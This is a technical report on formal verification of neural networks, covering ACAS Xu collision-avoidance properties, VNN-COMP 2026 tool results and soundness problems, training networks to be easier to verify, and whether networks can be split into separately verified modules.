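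Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Such a rule is easy to state because every input has a physical meaning. An engineer can write "directly ahead" as a range of angles and "close" as a range of distances, and a pilot could check that the ranges make sense. The proof covers every combination of values in those ranges.

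Researchers now check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The original solver took from seconds to days per problem and never finished some. In 2026 the organisers allowed 116 seconds per problem, and three tools solved all 186. One of them, PyRAT, took less than two seconds on most problems and 25 seconds on one. Graphics processors explain part of this progress, but better algorithms clearly matter too, since nnenum solved 183 problems without a graphics processor.

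The answers were 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, so some of these networks break some of the rules. Each counterexample describes a specific encounter that an engineer can replay and examine. A newer set of 50 problems tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning roughly that their outputs move in a consistent direction as an input increases. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 problems.

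A proof about ACAS Xu concerns the advice at a single moment and doesn't show that an aircraft that follows the advice for a minute will avoid the intruder. To prove something about behaviour over time, engineers must include a model of how the vehicle moves. One of the 2026 test sets does this for a small quadrotor, and the two leading tools solved all 80 problems. But the test set's designers made the problems easier for the tools by replacing the equations of flight with a small neural network that approximates them, so the proofs apply to the approximate quadrotor.

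### Why image networks get weaker guarantees

There are no such rules for a network that classifies photographs, because nobody can write "this is a dog" as a condition on pixels. Bollig remarks that someone who could write that condition would probably not need a neural network.

Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take one image that the network classifies correctly and prove that the classification stays the same when every pixel value changes by at most some small amount ε. With ε = 1/255, each colour value can move one step up or down on its usual scale. For a small image with 3,072 values, this covers about 10^1,465 digital images, far more than anyone could test, but they all look the same to a person. If the original image is a photograph of a dog, the proof doesn't apply to another photograph of that dog. Somebody also still has to supply the correct label for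 the original image.

Robustness to physical changes is harder to establish. One set of problems in the competition involves a camera moving inside a room, which is closer to what a robot needs, but it covers only movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

Some researchers have found a clever way to give image networks meaningful inputs. In one example from the competition, they train a second network to generate pictures of a car from five inputs, one for the car's distance and four that control the rest of the scene. They then feed these pictures to the network that estimates distance. Because the combined network has only those five inputs, they can specify directly that the estimated distance must be close to the chosen one. The best tools solved 20 of the example's 21 problems. However, the hard part of the specification, describing the possible pictures, is left to the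 generator, which is itself a trained network. The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that these include everything a real camera might see.

### How large a network can be

The competition has run every year since 2020, and its rules are a fair test of general ability. The organisers run all tools on computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer costs 150. In the main part of the 2026 competition there were 3,373 problems:

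| Tool | Problems solved | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN, which several American universities and one German one develop together, also won in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked only seven tools. It combines bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch and bound, as described above.

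Its results on particular sets of networks show no simple relation to size:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

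VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the tool solved every problem on VGG16 and only 62% of those on the transformers.

The choice of problems explains part of this. Some VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which barely affects most of the network. The transformer set excludes every problem that simple bounds could easily prove and every one for which a counterexample was found, so only difficult ones remain.

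The type of calculation also matters. VGG16 consists of linear steps, ReLUs and steps that take the largest of several numbers. Straight lines approximate all of these fairly well. A transformer also multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and divides exponentials by sums of exponentials. If two numbers can each vary between −1 and 1, no flat surface stays close to their product, and the approximation errors build up from layer to layer.

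Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen wrote a program that rewrites a network to have fewer stable neurons but give the same outputs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Memory is one practical limit on the size of network that can be verified. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that standard programs for bound propagation have to hold the weights and the coefficients of the bounding lines on a single graphics processor. The paper adapts techniques from the training of large models to spread this data over several processors. This lets a tool attempt larger networks, but it doesn't make the bounds tighter.

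### Language models

The competition's language problems show how far verification is from covering a chatbot. Their designers wanted to guarantee that a chatbot will recognise when a user asks whether it is a machine, or asks a medical question. They used a language model to turn each sentence into a short list of numbers, and trained a very small network, with 128 hidden neurons, to classify the lists. For each sentence, they generated variants with the same meaning and found the smallest box containing their lists of numbers. The verifier had to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

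The two leading tools settled all 1,080 of these problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But the proofs cover only what happens after the language model turns text into numbers. They guarantee nothing about a new paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box.

Researchers have begun to verify language models themselves. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a relative of the zonotope method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The aim is to prove that the model's choice of next word, or part of a word, stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. Tracking how the change affects the scores of all 50,257 entries in GPT-2's vocabulary would take too much computation, so the method tracks the leading candidates closely and uses a cruder bound for the rest. In one comparison on 50 samples, it was too cautious on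 25 and produced no unsound results.

This is again local robustness, for one step after one prompt. Most of the altered inputs don't correspond to any text a user could type.

Another approach changes the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a model of GPT-2's size and replaces one small mechanism that handles quotation marks with a short symbolic program. It then proves several properties of that mechanism over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The original GPT-2 remains unverified. NeuralSAT's developers have also proposed ZonoGPT, a method for larger models of this family.

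Today's leading language models are far larger than GPT-2, and even a much faster verifier could not prove them safe without a set Y of acceptable outputs. Nobody knows how to define "harmless advice" as a set of word sequences.

### Whether the verifiers can be trusted

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it, and eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong result. Totals of wrong results can mislead because they combine two kinds of error. A tool may give an invalid counterexample, which wastes an engineer's time, or report a proof of something false, which could get someone killed. Agate had 955 wrong results, and its developer traced the invalid counterexamples among them to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

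False proofs are also harder to detect than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the organisers usually have no independent way to check a proof, so they discover that one is false only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer problems, for example, ACT reported proofs for all 200, while no other tool managed more than 123. ACT may have a better method, but it gave wrong answers on two other sets of problems. The designers of the vision transformer set had removed nearly all the problems with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools.

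Researchers have responded by building problems with known answers, such as the logic puzzles described earlier. Another set contains counterexamples hidden where the usual attacks are unlikely to find them. On that set's 60 problems, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong results and α,β-CROWN gave one, its only wrong result in the competition.

Some of the "proofs" are intended only as probable answers. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for the extreme outputs, and its developer states that its positive answers are highly probable but unsound. For larger networks, NNV has a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The competition awards these answers the same points as a real proof unless someone refutes them.

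Even when the tool has no bugs, rounding can cause a different problem. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the computer cannot store 100,000,001 exactly. Subtracting 100,000,000 before adding the 1 gives 1. Two processors may add up the same neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each.

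Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that verification tools often treat networks as if they used exact real numbers, so a proof may not apply to the network that actually runs. They add that ONNX, the standard file format for networks in this field, has no formal definition of what a file means. Their new specification language lets engineers state which type of number they intend, and they checked the language's definition in a proof assistant.

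The organisers changed their rules in 2026 for similar reasons. They had accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a tiny amount, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right. A counterexample must now respect the input limits exactly. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, it still earns points but does not count as evidence against another tool's proof. PyRAT offers a stronger guarantee that accounts for rounding errors, but only for calculations on a CPU, and its developers use GPUs for large networks.

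The most promising remedy is a proof checker, like the one the seL4 team used. For branch and bound, the verifier would record how it split the problem and which lines it used in each case. In the second example above, the record would be the split at x = 0 and one line of arithmetic for each side. The checker would only need to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right. Several groups have built verifiers that produce such records, and Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Roy and colleagues point out that vague specifications have held this work back, since a proof can't be checked without an exact statement of what it is supposed to show.

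Checkable proofs would be especially useful for Vibecheck, the tool in second place. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made it in two months by directing an AI system, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, to write the code. It solved 98% as many problems as α,β-CROWN, which rests on years of published research, and the organisers found no wrong results. This impressive record comes from testing, so the arithmetic from the start of the report applies. Nobody refuted any of the 1,947 proofs Vibecheck reported. Assuming that any false proof would have been discovered and that future problems resemble these, this shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 650 of its proofs are false. Civil aircraft require a much smaller chance of error. A proof checker would make Vibecheck's error rate irrelevant, as it does when a language model writes the proof.

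## What makes one neural network easier to verify than another

The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to whether a network can be verified than the network's size, which was a poor guide in the competition results. Unstable neurons are ReLU neurons that are on for some allowed inputs and off for others.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, compared a network of 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, with a network of 200 ReLUs, all unstable. They expected the larger network to be much easier to verify, because in the worst case a verifier has to check 2^100 combinations for it and 2^200 for the smaller one.

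Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. They built networks whose first layers turn every allowed input into the same list of numbers. The later layers always receive the same input, so all their neurons are stable, however many there are. Four of the five verifiers tested proved all five such networks robust, in under six seconds on average. The fifth did not support the design.

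### The same function, written two ways

Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3. Then ReLU(z) is stable, and the verifier can simply replace it with z. Now consider a longer expression:

ReLU(ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2).

If z is 2 or more, the first inner term is z − 2 and the second is 0. If z is less than 2, the first is 0 and the second is 2 − z. Either way, subtracting the second from the first gives z − 2, and adding 2 gives z, so the two expressions are always equal. However, z − 2 and 2 − z both range from −1 to 1, so the longer expression contains two unstable neurons.

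With the straight-line bounds described earlier, a verifier can show only that the longer expression lies within ½ of z, even with the best slopes. To get the exact answer, it has to split the problem at z = 2. Rewriting 20 independent neurons this way may leave the verifier with about a million cases instead of one.

Li and Nguyen automated the trick in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025). Their program, ReluSplitter, finds stable neurons that are always on and replaces each with a trio like the one above. They proved that the new network gives the same outputs as the old one, so the same properties hold for both.

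The rewritten network is also larger, which could slow a verifier by itself. To separate the two effects, Li and Nguyen made a third version of each network with the same number of added neurons but no added instability. They started from problems that verifiers could solve within one or two minutes. The table gives the time taken on each new version as a multiple of the time on the original, for two of the four tools they tested:

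| Networks | Tool | Enlarged only, mean | Destabilised, mean | Destabilised, median | Destabilised, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| Digit classifiers | α,β-CROWN | 1.1 | 12.6 | 1.1 | 149.8 |
| Digit classifiers | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 66.2 |
| Photo classifiers (Oval21) | α,β-CROWN | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 26.2 |
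| Photo classifiers (Oval21) | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 45.5 |
| Photo classifiers (ResNet) | α,β-CROWN | 4.1 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 186.2 |
| Photo classifiers (ResNet) | NeuralSAT | 1.1 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 79.4 |

Extra size alone usually made little difference. The exception was α,β-CROWN, which timed out on some enlarged ResNets even though it solved both the original and the destabilised versions. Li and Nguyen regard this as a quirk of the tool that deserves investigation.

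The medians are far below the means because many of the original problems were trivial. On those, a tool spends most of its time starting up and reading files, so a few more unstable neurons barely change the total. Solving times rose much more on the harder problems, but runs stopped at the time limit, so the full increase is unknown. Li and Nguyen reran 55 destabilised photo-classifier problems on which a tool had timed out, allowing 20 minutes for each. Only seven were solved, although every original version had taken less than two minutes.

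Better tools can overcome some of this difficulty. The 2026 competition included 120 problems that mixed original and destabilised networks, and allowed three times as long for the destabilised ones. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, while NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT 94.

So the difficulty of a proof depends on how a function is written as well as on what it computes. When a verifier fails on a network, an equivalent network may exist that it could verify easily, but finding one is hard. A program could search for ReluSplitter's trios and undo them, but redundant parts of a trained network need not follow any known pattern.

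### What the count of unstable neurons leaves out

Troxell and colleagues tested how well several measures predict that a verifier will run out of time. One was the share of unstable neurons. Another was the number of inputs that really affect the margin, which is the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of its closest rival. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the sensitivities of the margin to each input, they calculate

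(|g₁| + |g₂| + …)² / (g₁² + g₂² + …).

One measure of a verification problem is how many of the network's inputs matter. With four inputs, it is 1 if only one matters and 4 if all matter equally. When this number was small, the share of unstable neurons had little effect on how often the tools timed out. This is probably because a verifier can split the range of one or two important inputs into small pieces, and many neurons become stable within each piece. It can't do this for a thousand inputs at once. On seven of the Oval21 photo problems, the number was above 1,000, and at most two of the five tools solved each one.

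Loose bounds can make even a simple network hard to verify. In one construction, the margin behaves almost identically across all allowed inputs, and the correct answer can be proved by checking corners of the input box. Verifiers still slowed down or timed out as the gap grew between the true margin and the margin computed from simple interval bounds.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on the verifier. Another construction uses pairs of unstable neurons arranged so that at least one of each pair is always on. PyRAT proved all 14 networks built this way robust, in 21 seconds on average, while α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT six and Marabou two. A design that is easy to verify with today's tools may therefore not be easy with future ones.

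### Training networks to be easy to verify

If unstable neurons are costly, engineers can try to avoid them during training. Xiao and colleagues did this in 2018 by adding a penalty. For each neuron, their program calculates a lower bound l and an upper bound u on its input, then adds

−tanh(1 + u·l)

to the quantity that training tries to minimise. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. A stable neuron with l = 1 and u = 3 contributes almost −1, while an unstable one with l = −1 and u = 3 contributes about 0.96. Training therefore pushes both bounds to the same side of zero.

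One experiment used a network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. It was trained on images altered to fool it (adversarial training), with each pixel's brightness allowed to change by up to a tenth of its full range. The network was 99.17% accurate, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 19 of the first 100 test images, even with an hour for each. Encouraging small weights during training and then deleting the smallest raised certified accuracy to 89.13% over the whole test set, with an average solving time of 11.7 seconds. Also removing some ReLUs raised certified accuracy to 91.58% and cut the average solving time to 6.4 seconds, while ordinary accuracy was still 98.94%.

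The stability penalty then raised certified accuracy to 94.33% and cut the average time to 0.49 seconds. Much of the total gain had already come from simpler weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, certified accuracy was 45.93% for changes of up to 2/255, with an average time of 13.5 seconds, and 20.27% for changes of up to 8/255, with an average time of 22.3 seconds.

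*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that needs no bounds. For each training image, the method searches nearby images for the one that most changes the neurons' behaviour. It then adjusts the weights so that the neurons respond similarly to both images. Because neurons switch abruptly between "on" and "off", the method instead compares the pattern of values in each layer, using a measure that varies smoothly.

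They compared this with the 2018 penalty on three digit classifiers. These are the results when each pixel may change by a fifth of its range, with a limit of 120 seconds per image:

| Parameters | Training | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Stable neurons | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | Penalty | 98.9% | 79.0% | 25.2% | 28.0 s |
| 160,000 | Consistency | 98.8% | 92.2% | 64.5% | 7.3 s |
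| 170,000 | Penalty | 99.2% | 71.8% | 20.5% | 39.1 s |
| 170,000 | Consistency | 98.9% | 91.8% | 68.0% | 8.7 s |
| 1.9 million | Penalty | 99.3% | 1.5% | 4.3% | 113.1 s |
| 1.9 million | Consistency | 99.0% | 46.3% | 68.7% | 68.4 s |

The new method made far more proofs possible and lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. But the comparison may be unfair to the penalty. For changes of up to three-tenths of the range, Xiao and colleagues had reported a certified accuracy of 80.68%, while Liu and colleagues got 3.9% from the penalty on their 170,000-parameter network. Xiao and colleagues also simplified the weights in their 2018 work, which may explain part of the difference. When Liu and colleagues combined the penalty with their own method, certified accuracy rose from 3.9% to 79.0%, and ordinary accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

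A high share of stable neurons doesn't guarantee a proof. With the same larger changes, 52.5% of the neurons in the biggest consistency-trained network were stable, yet the verifier proved nothing about it within the time limit. In a big network, the unstable half can be too many neurons to split. Many of the properties the verifier failed to prove may well be true, since the network classified 91.9% of the images correctly under a strong attack.

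### Training on the bounds themselves

A third approach uses the verifier's arithmetic during training. For each training image, the program calculates interval bounds on the network's output scores across all allowed changes to the image. It then adjusts the weights to improve the worst case those bounds permit, in which the correct answer has its lowest score and the other answers have their highest.

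Training on interval bounds affects how a network represents a function as well as which function it computes. It penalises loose bounds, so it favours networks for which simple interval arithmetic gives nearly exact bounds. Liu and colleagues object that this training is slow and can be unstable.

Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent version of this method. These are the networks behind the 60,000 checks mentioned earlier, 10,000 for each network, in which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a harder collection with 200 classes:

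| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wider | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

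Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is well above the 2018 figures, but the time limit is about eight times as long. Ordinary accuracy is still low, and researchers disagree about how much of the loss in accuracy is unavoidable.

The 2,994 timeouts alone took about 35 days of running time. They add 66 seconds to the average time per image for the standard network at 2/255, and 143 seconds for the wider one. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a bottleneck, because better training has limited use if establishing the guarantees takes too much computing time.

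In the first two rows, the wider network's accuracy is 1.8 points higher than the standard one's, but its certified accuracy is 5.8 points lower. Certified accuracy counts only the proofs that the verifier finished, so the wider network may actually be more robust but harder to verify. If every input on which the verifier timed out were robust, robust accuracy would be 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the standard one. Extra width also doesn't always reduce certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the wider network had slightly higher accuracy and certified accuracy.

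Kaulen selected 60 of the checks for the 2026 competition, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck solved 33. SuperSimple, which does no splitting, found 11 counterexamples but no proofs, so even networks trained on simple bounds can require an elaborate search to verify.

### Networks with a special form

Instead of relying on training, a designer can choose a form that makes proofs easier. A two-level lattice network contains N linear functions, arranged in M groups that may overlap. It takes the smallest value in each group and returns the largest of those M results. For example,

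max(min(x, 2 − x), 0)

has three linear functions in two groups. Its graph is a tent that rises to 1 at x = 1 and falls back to 0.

A verifier can prove that the output never exceeds 1 by checking, for each group, whether all its functions can be above 1 at the same input. In the first group, that would require x to be both greater than 1 and less than 1. In the second, 0 would have to be greater than 1. Both are impossible, so the output never exceeds 1. A larger lattice needs M such checks, and standard methods for linear problems handle each quickly.

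Proving that the output never falls below some value c takes more work, because the output is below c only if every group contains a function below c. With two inputs, each function equals c along at most one line, and N lines divide the plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions. For 64 functions, it is enough to check one point in each of at most 2,081 regions. That is far fewer than the cases 64 unstable neurons could produce, but the number of regions grows steeply with the number of inputs, so the method would be impractical for an image with thousands of pixels.

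James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, proposed a set of lattice problems for the competition so that people could compare specialised algorithms with general tools. No specialised tool took part in 2026, so the results don't measure how much faster one would be, but they do show that general tools can solve these problems. Five of the 13 entrants solved all 32 within a limit of about ten minutes each, although one, SobolBox, relies on sampling rather than proof. Two others missed one problem each. nnenum solved only 14, and n2v found all 12 counterexamples but proved none of the 20 true properties.

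The general tools did this without the special form. Sixty-four linear functions of two inputs need only 192 coefficients, plus a list of the groups. Many tools accept only ordinary layered networks, so Ferlez rewrote the lattices in that form, and the largest network has 67 million parameters, many of them zero. The networks were also randomly generated and have two inputs, so they are weak evidence of whether a lattice could do a useful job in a car or an aircraft.

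### Whether people can understand them

A small lattice such as the tent is easy to read because each part is a simple rule and the groups show how the rules combine. In a lattice with 64 functions in 64 groups, a person could still look up any single rule but would struggle to predict the output without a computer.

Stable neurons help less. If every neuron is stable around a photograph, the network acts there as one linear function, and an engineer could list how much each pixel raises or lowers each score. For a CIFAR-10 image, that list would have 3,072 numbers per score, and they would apply only to that image and others very similar to it. The neurons would still not represent anything a person could name. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, robustness, stability and time, but did not test whether people understood their networks better.

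There are also cases where a proof is easy for a person and hard for a tool. One of Troxell and colleagues' constructions relies on the fact that

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c)

is never negative if b is greater than c. A reader can see this at once, because ReLU never decreases. But suppose s lies between −2 and 2, with b = 1 and c = 0. A verifier that bounds the two terms separately finds that the first can be as low as 0 and the second as high as 2, so the difference might be −2. The networks repeat this pattern many times, and each of the five tools proved only 31 to 36 of the 46 robust. The same tools, apart from the one that did not support the design, needed only seconds for the networks whose first layers produce a constant, even though the layers after that can be as large and as meaningless to a person as anyone likes.

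## Whether a neural network can be split into separately verified modules

The parts of a single neural network could in principle have contracts like those for the car's sensor, planner and brakes. Each contract would state what the part guarantees about the numbers it passes on.

A useful part would need a small interface, because the verifier must check every combination of values the contract permits there. It would also need a property that can be stated at that interface, holds for every allowed input, and is strong enough to support the proof of the next part. The planner's contract with the sensor worked because only one number, the reported distance, passed between them, and engineers could say how accurate it had to be.

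Layers are the obvious candidates for modules, since a network is already a chain of them. But thousands of numbers may pass from one layer to the next, and engineers can rarely interpret them. According to *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), layers are also not modules in the network-science sense, because neurons within a layer are not directly connected to each other.

### Groups of connected neurons

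The 2020 paper looked instead for groups of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. It measured the strength of a connection by the absolute value of its weight. For each group, it calculated what share of the neurons' total connection strength led outside the group. An algorithm then searched for a division into four groups that kept these shares low.

The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the researchers had deleted 90% of the weights. They trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer and searched for groups again. These are the average shares of connection strength that led outside a group:

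| Training images | Trained network | Trained with dropout | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 50% | 46% | 51% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 47% | 43% | 50% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 52% | 46% | 50% |

Training created some structure, especially with dropout. All 20 clothing networks had better-separated groups than any of their 320 shuffled versions. But even in the best row, 43% of a typical group's connection strength led outside it, so its contract would have to cover a lot of interaction with the other groups. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

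In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues extended this work to larger networks, dividing each network into 12 groups. Six well-known image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. A medium-sized classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was usually no more clusterable than its shuffled versions unless training combined dropout with the deletion of small weights.

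They also tried to encourage groups to form. In one experiment, each image showed two digits side by side and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could process the two halves separately. These networks were more clusterable, relative to shuffled versions of themselves, than networks trained on pairs of identical digits. In another experiment, a penalty during training produced clearer groups in a small network with little loss of accuracy.

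The aim was to make networks easier to interpret, and the measure is a poor guide to whether a proof could use the groups. It depends only on the weights, so it doesn't show what a group computes. A verifier also can't ignore a connection just because it is weak, since it can still matter a great deal if the number it carries is large or if there are thousands like it.

### Modules that share their neurons

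A network might also contain modules that no search for groups of neurons would find. Suppose a network computes two unrelated quantities, a and b, and stores them in two neurons as

h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b.

Each neuron depends on both a and b. But (h₁ + h₂)/2 gives a and (h₁ − h₂)/2 gives b, so recombining the neurons' values separates the two quantities exactly.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for three kinds of separate modules: sets of neurons, sets of directions after a rotation, and sets of directions after a more general linear transformation. They tested whether disabling one module damaged only one task and disabling the other module damaged only the other task.

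One experiment used recurrent networks, which process their inputs over a series of time steps, trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. In one of the tasks that Saha and colleagues compared, the network had to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus. In the other, it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. Their score rises when disabling a module damages the intended task and falls when it damages the other:

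| Non-linear function in the network | Separate neurons | After rotation | After a general linear transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

So the tanh networks, which earlier researchers had judged non-modular, do contain partly separate functions. Saha and colleagues also report separate directions for content and style in vision models, and for grammar and meaning in language models. They tested these directions by retrieval, checking, for example, whether an image's nearest neighbours in the "style" directions shared its style.

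A verifier could apply the rotation exactly, because it is a linear step. The difficulty is the next non-linear step, which acts on the neurons rather than the rotated directions. In the example above, ReLU(h₁) is ReLU(a + b), so the effect of a on the next layer depends on b, and a contract about a alone would not be enough. A proof would also need the separation to hold for every allowed input, but the scores describe average performance on test trials.

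### One module for each class

Another approach is to divide a classifier into one component for each class. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) developed SAVED to test whether a trained classifier can be divided this way. SAVED copies the network for each class and learns which units to remove from each copy, without changing the remaining weights. The new classifier runs all the components and picks the class with the highest score.

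They required three things of the result:

- The new classifier must give a different answer from the original on at most 10% of difficult inputs. These are the 20% of inputs for which the original's top two scores were closest.
- For any two components, the units they share must be at most half of all the units that either uses.
- Each component must leave out at least 30% of the original's units.

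Only a small version of BERT, a 2018 language model, met all three criteria, and only when sorting DBpedia entries into 14 categories. The new classifier disagreed with the original on 5.2% of difficult inputs, the largest overlap between components was 36%, and each component left out half the units. On AG News, which has four categories of news story, the overlap was similar at 40%, but the disagreement was 21%. Two vision models, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, did not meet all three criteria on CIFAR-10 in any configuration. Their components shared nearly all their units whenever they kept the original's answers.

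These results are weaker evidence for natural modules than they appear. If two components each kept a random half of the units, they would share a quarter and use three-quarters between them, an overlap of one-third. The 36% overlap on DBpedia is close to that, so it doesn't show that the network had a distinct part for each category. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models of this kind largely preserve their behaviour when divided, but they tested only two language tasks, and the division failed on one of them.

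The paper's introduction states that decomposition makes verification significantly more scalable. However, the experiments measured disagreement, overlap and size, and did not involve running a verifier. The discussion of limitations leaves whether the components are useful for verification to future work.

For a DBpedia entry, a verifier could prove that the correct component's score always stays above some level and the other 13 stay below it. That would take 14 proofs, each about a network with half the units. But the proofs would apply to the new classifier, which sometimes disagrees with the original, so engineers would have to use the new one in the product.

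The failures on vision models may also be due more to how people usually train them than to a limit on what is possible. In *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers to use similar neurons for images of the same class, different neurons for different classes, and as few neurons as possible. They could then extract a module for each class. In the best cases, the modules averaged 2.1% of the original network's size and shared 1.4% of its weights, and the classifier kept its accuracy. They wanted modules that developers could reuse and replace. Such small modules might also be much easier to verify, but that would need testing.

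### Cutting a network between its layers

In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) ran verifiers on the parts of a network without needing natural modules. Their tool, CoVeNN, cuts an ordinary network between layers and automatically finds a contract for each cut, which is a range for every number that crosses it. The tool favors cuts that few numbers cross and makes each part as large as the underlying verifier can handle.

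Duong and colleagues give an example with two inputs, one between −2 and 2 and the other between −1 and 1. The aim is to prove that the first output is always larger than the second. CoVeNN cuts the network at a point where two numbers cross, and tries several pairs of ranges:

| Source of the ranges | First number | Second number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier's quick bounds | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | True of the first part, but too loose to prove the second |
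| A search for extreme values | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | False, because some inputs give values outside them |
| A compromise between the two | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | The verifier cannot prove them for the first part |
| The compromise, corrected | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | Proved for the first part, and tight enough for the second |

The correction uses information from the failed proof. The verifier could not prove that the first number is at least −3, but it could prove that the number is never more than 1 below that, so the number is at least −4. CoVeNN can repeat the process for up to four rounds.

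They tested the tool on 140 robustness properties of seven image networks, with an hour for each property and a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Three of the networks were autoencoders, which compress an image through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. The table shows how many of the 20 properties of each network CoVeNN proved when it used NeuralSAT as the underlying verifier:

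| Network | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN, quick bounds only | CoVeNN, corrected ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 20 layers | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet, 38 layers | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet, 56 layers | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Autoencoder, basic | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 45 | 95 |

With α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier, the total rose from 11 to 59. Duong and colleagues think the gain was smaller largely because α,β-CROWN has limited support for one type of layer in the autoencoders.

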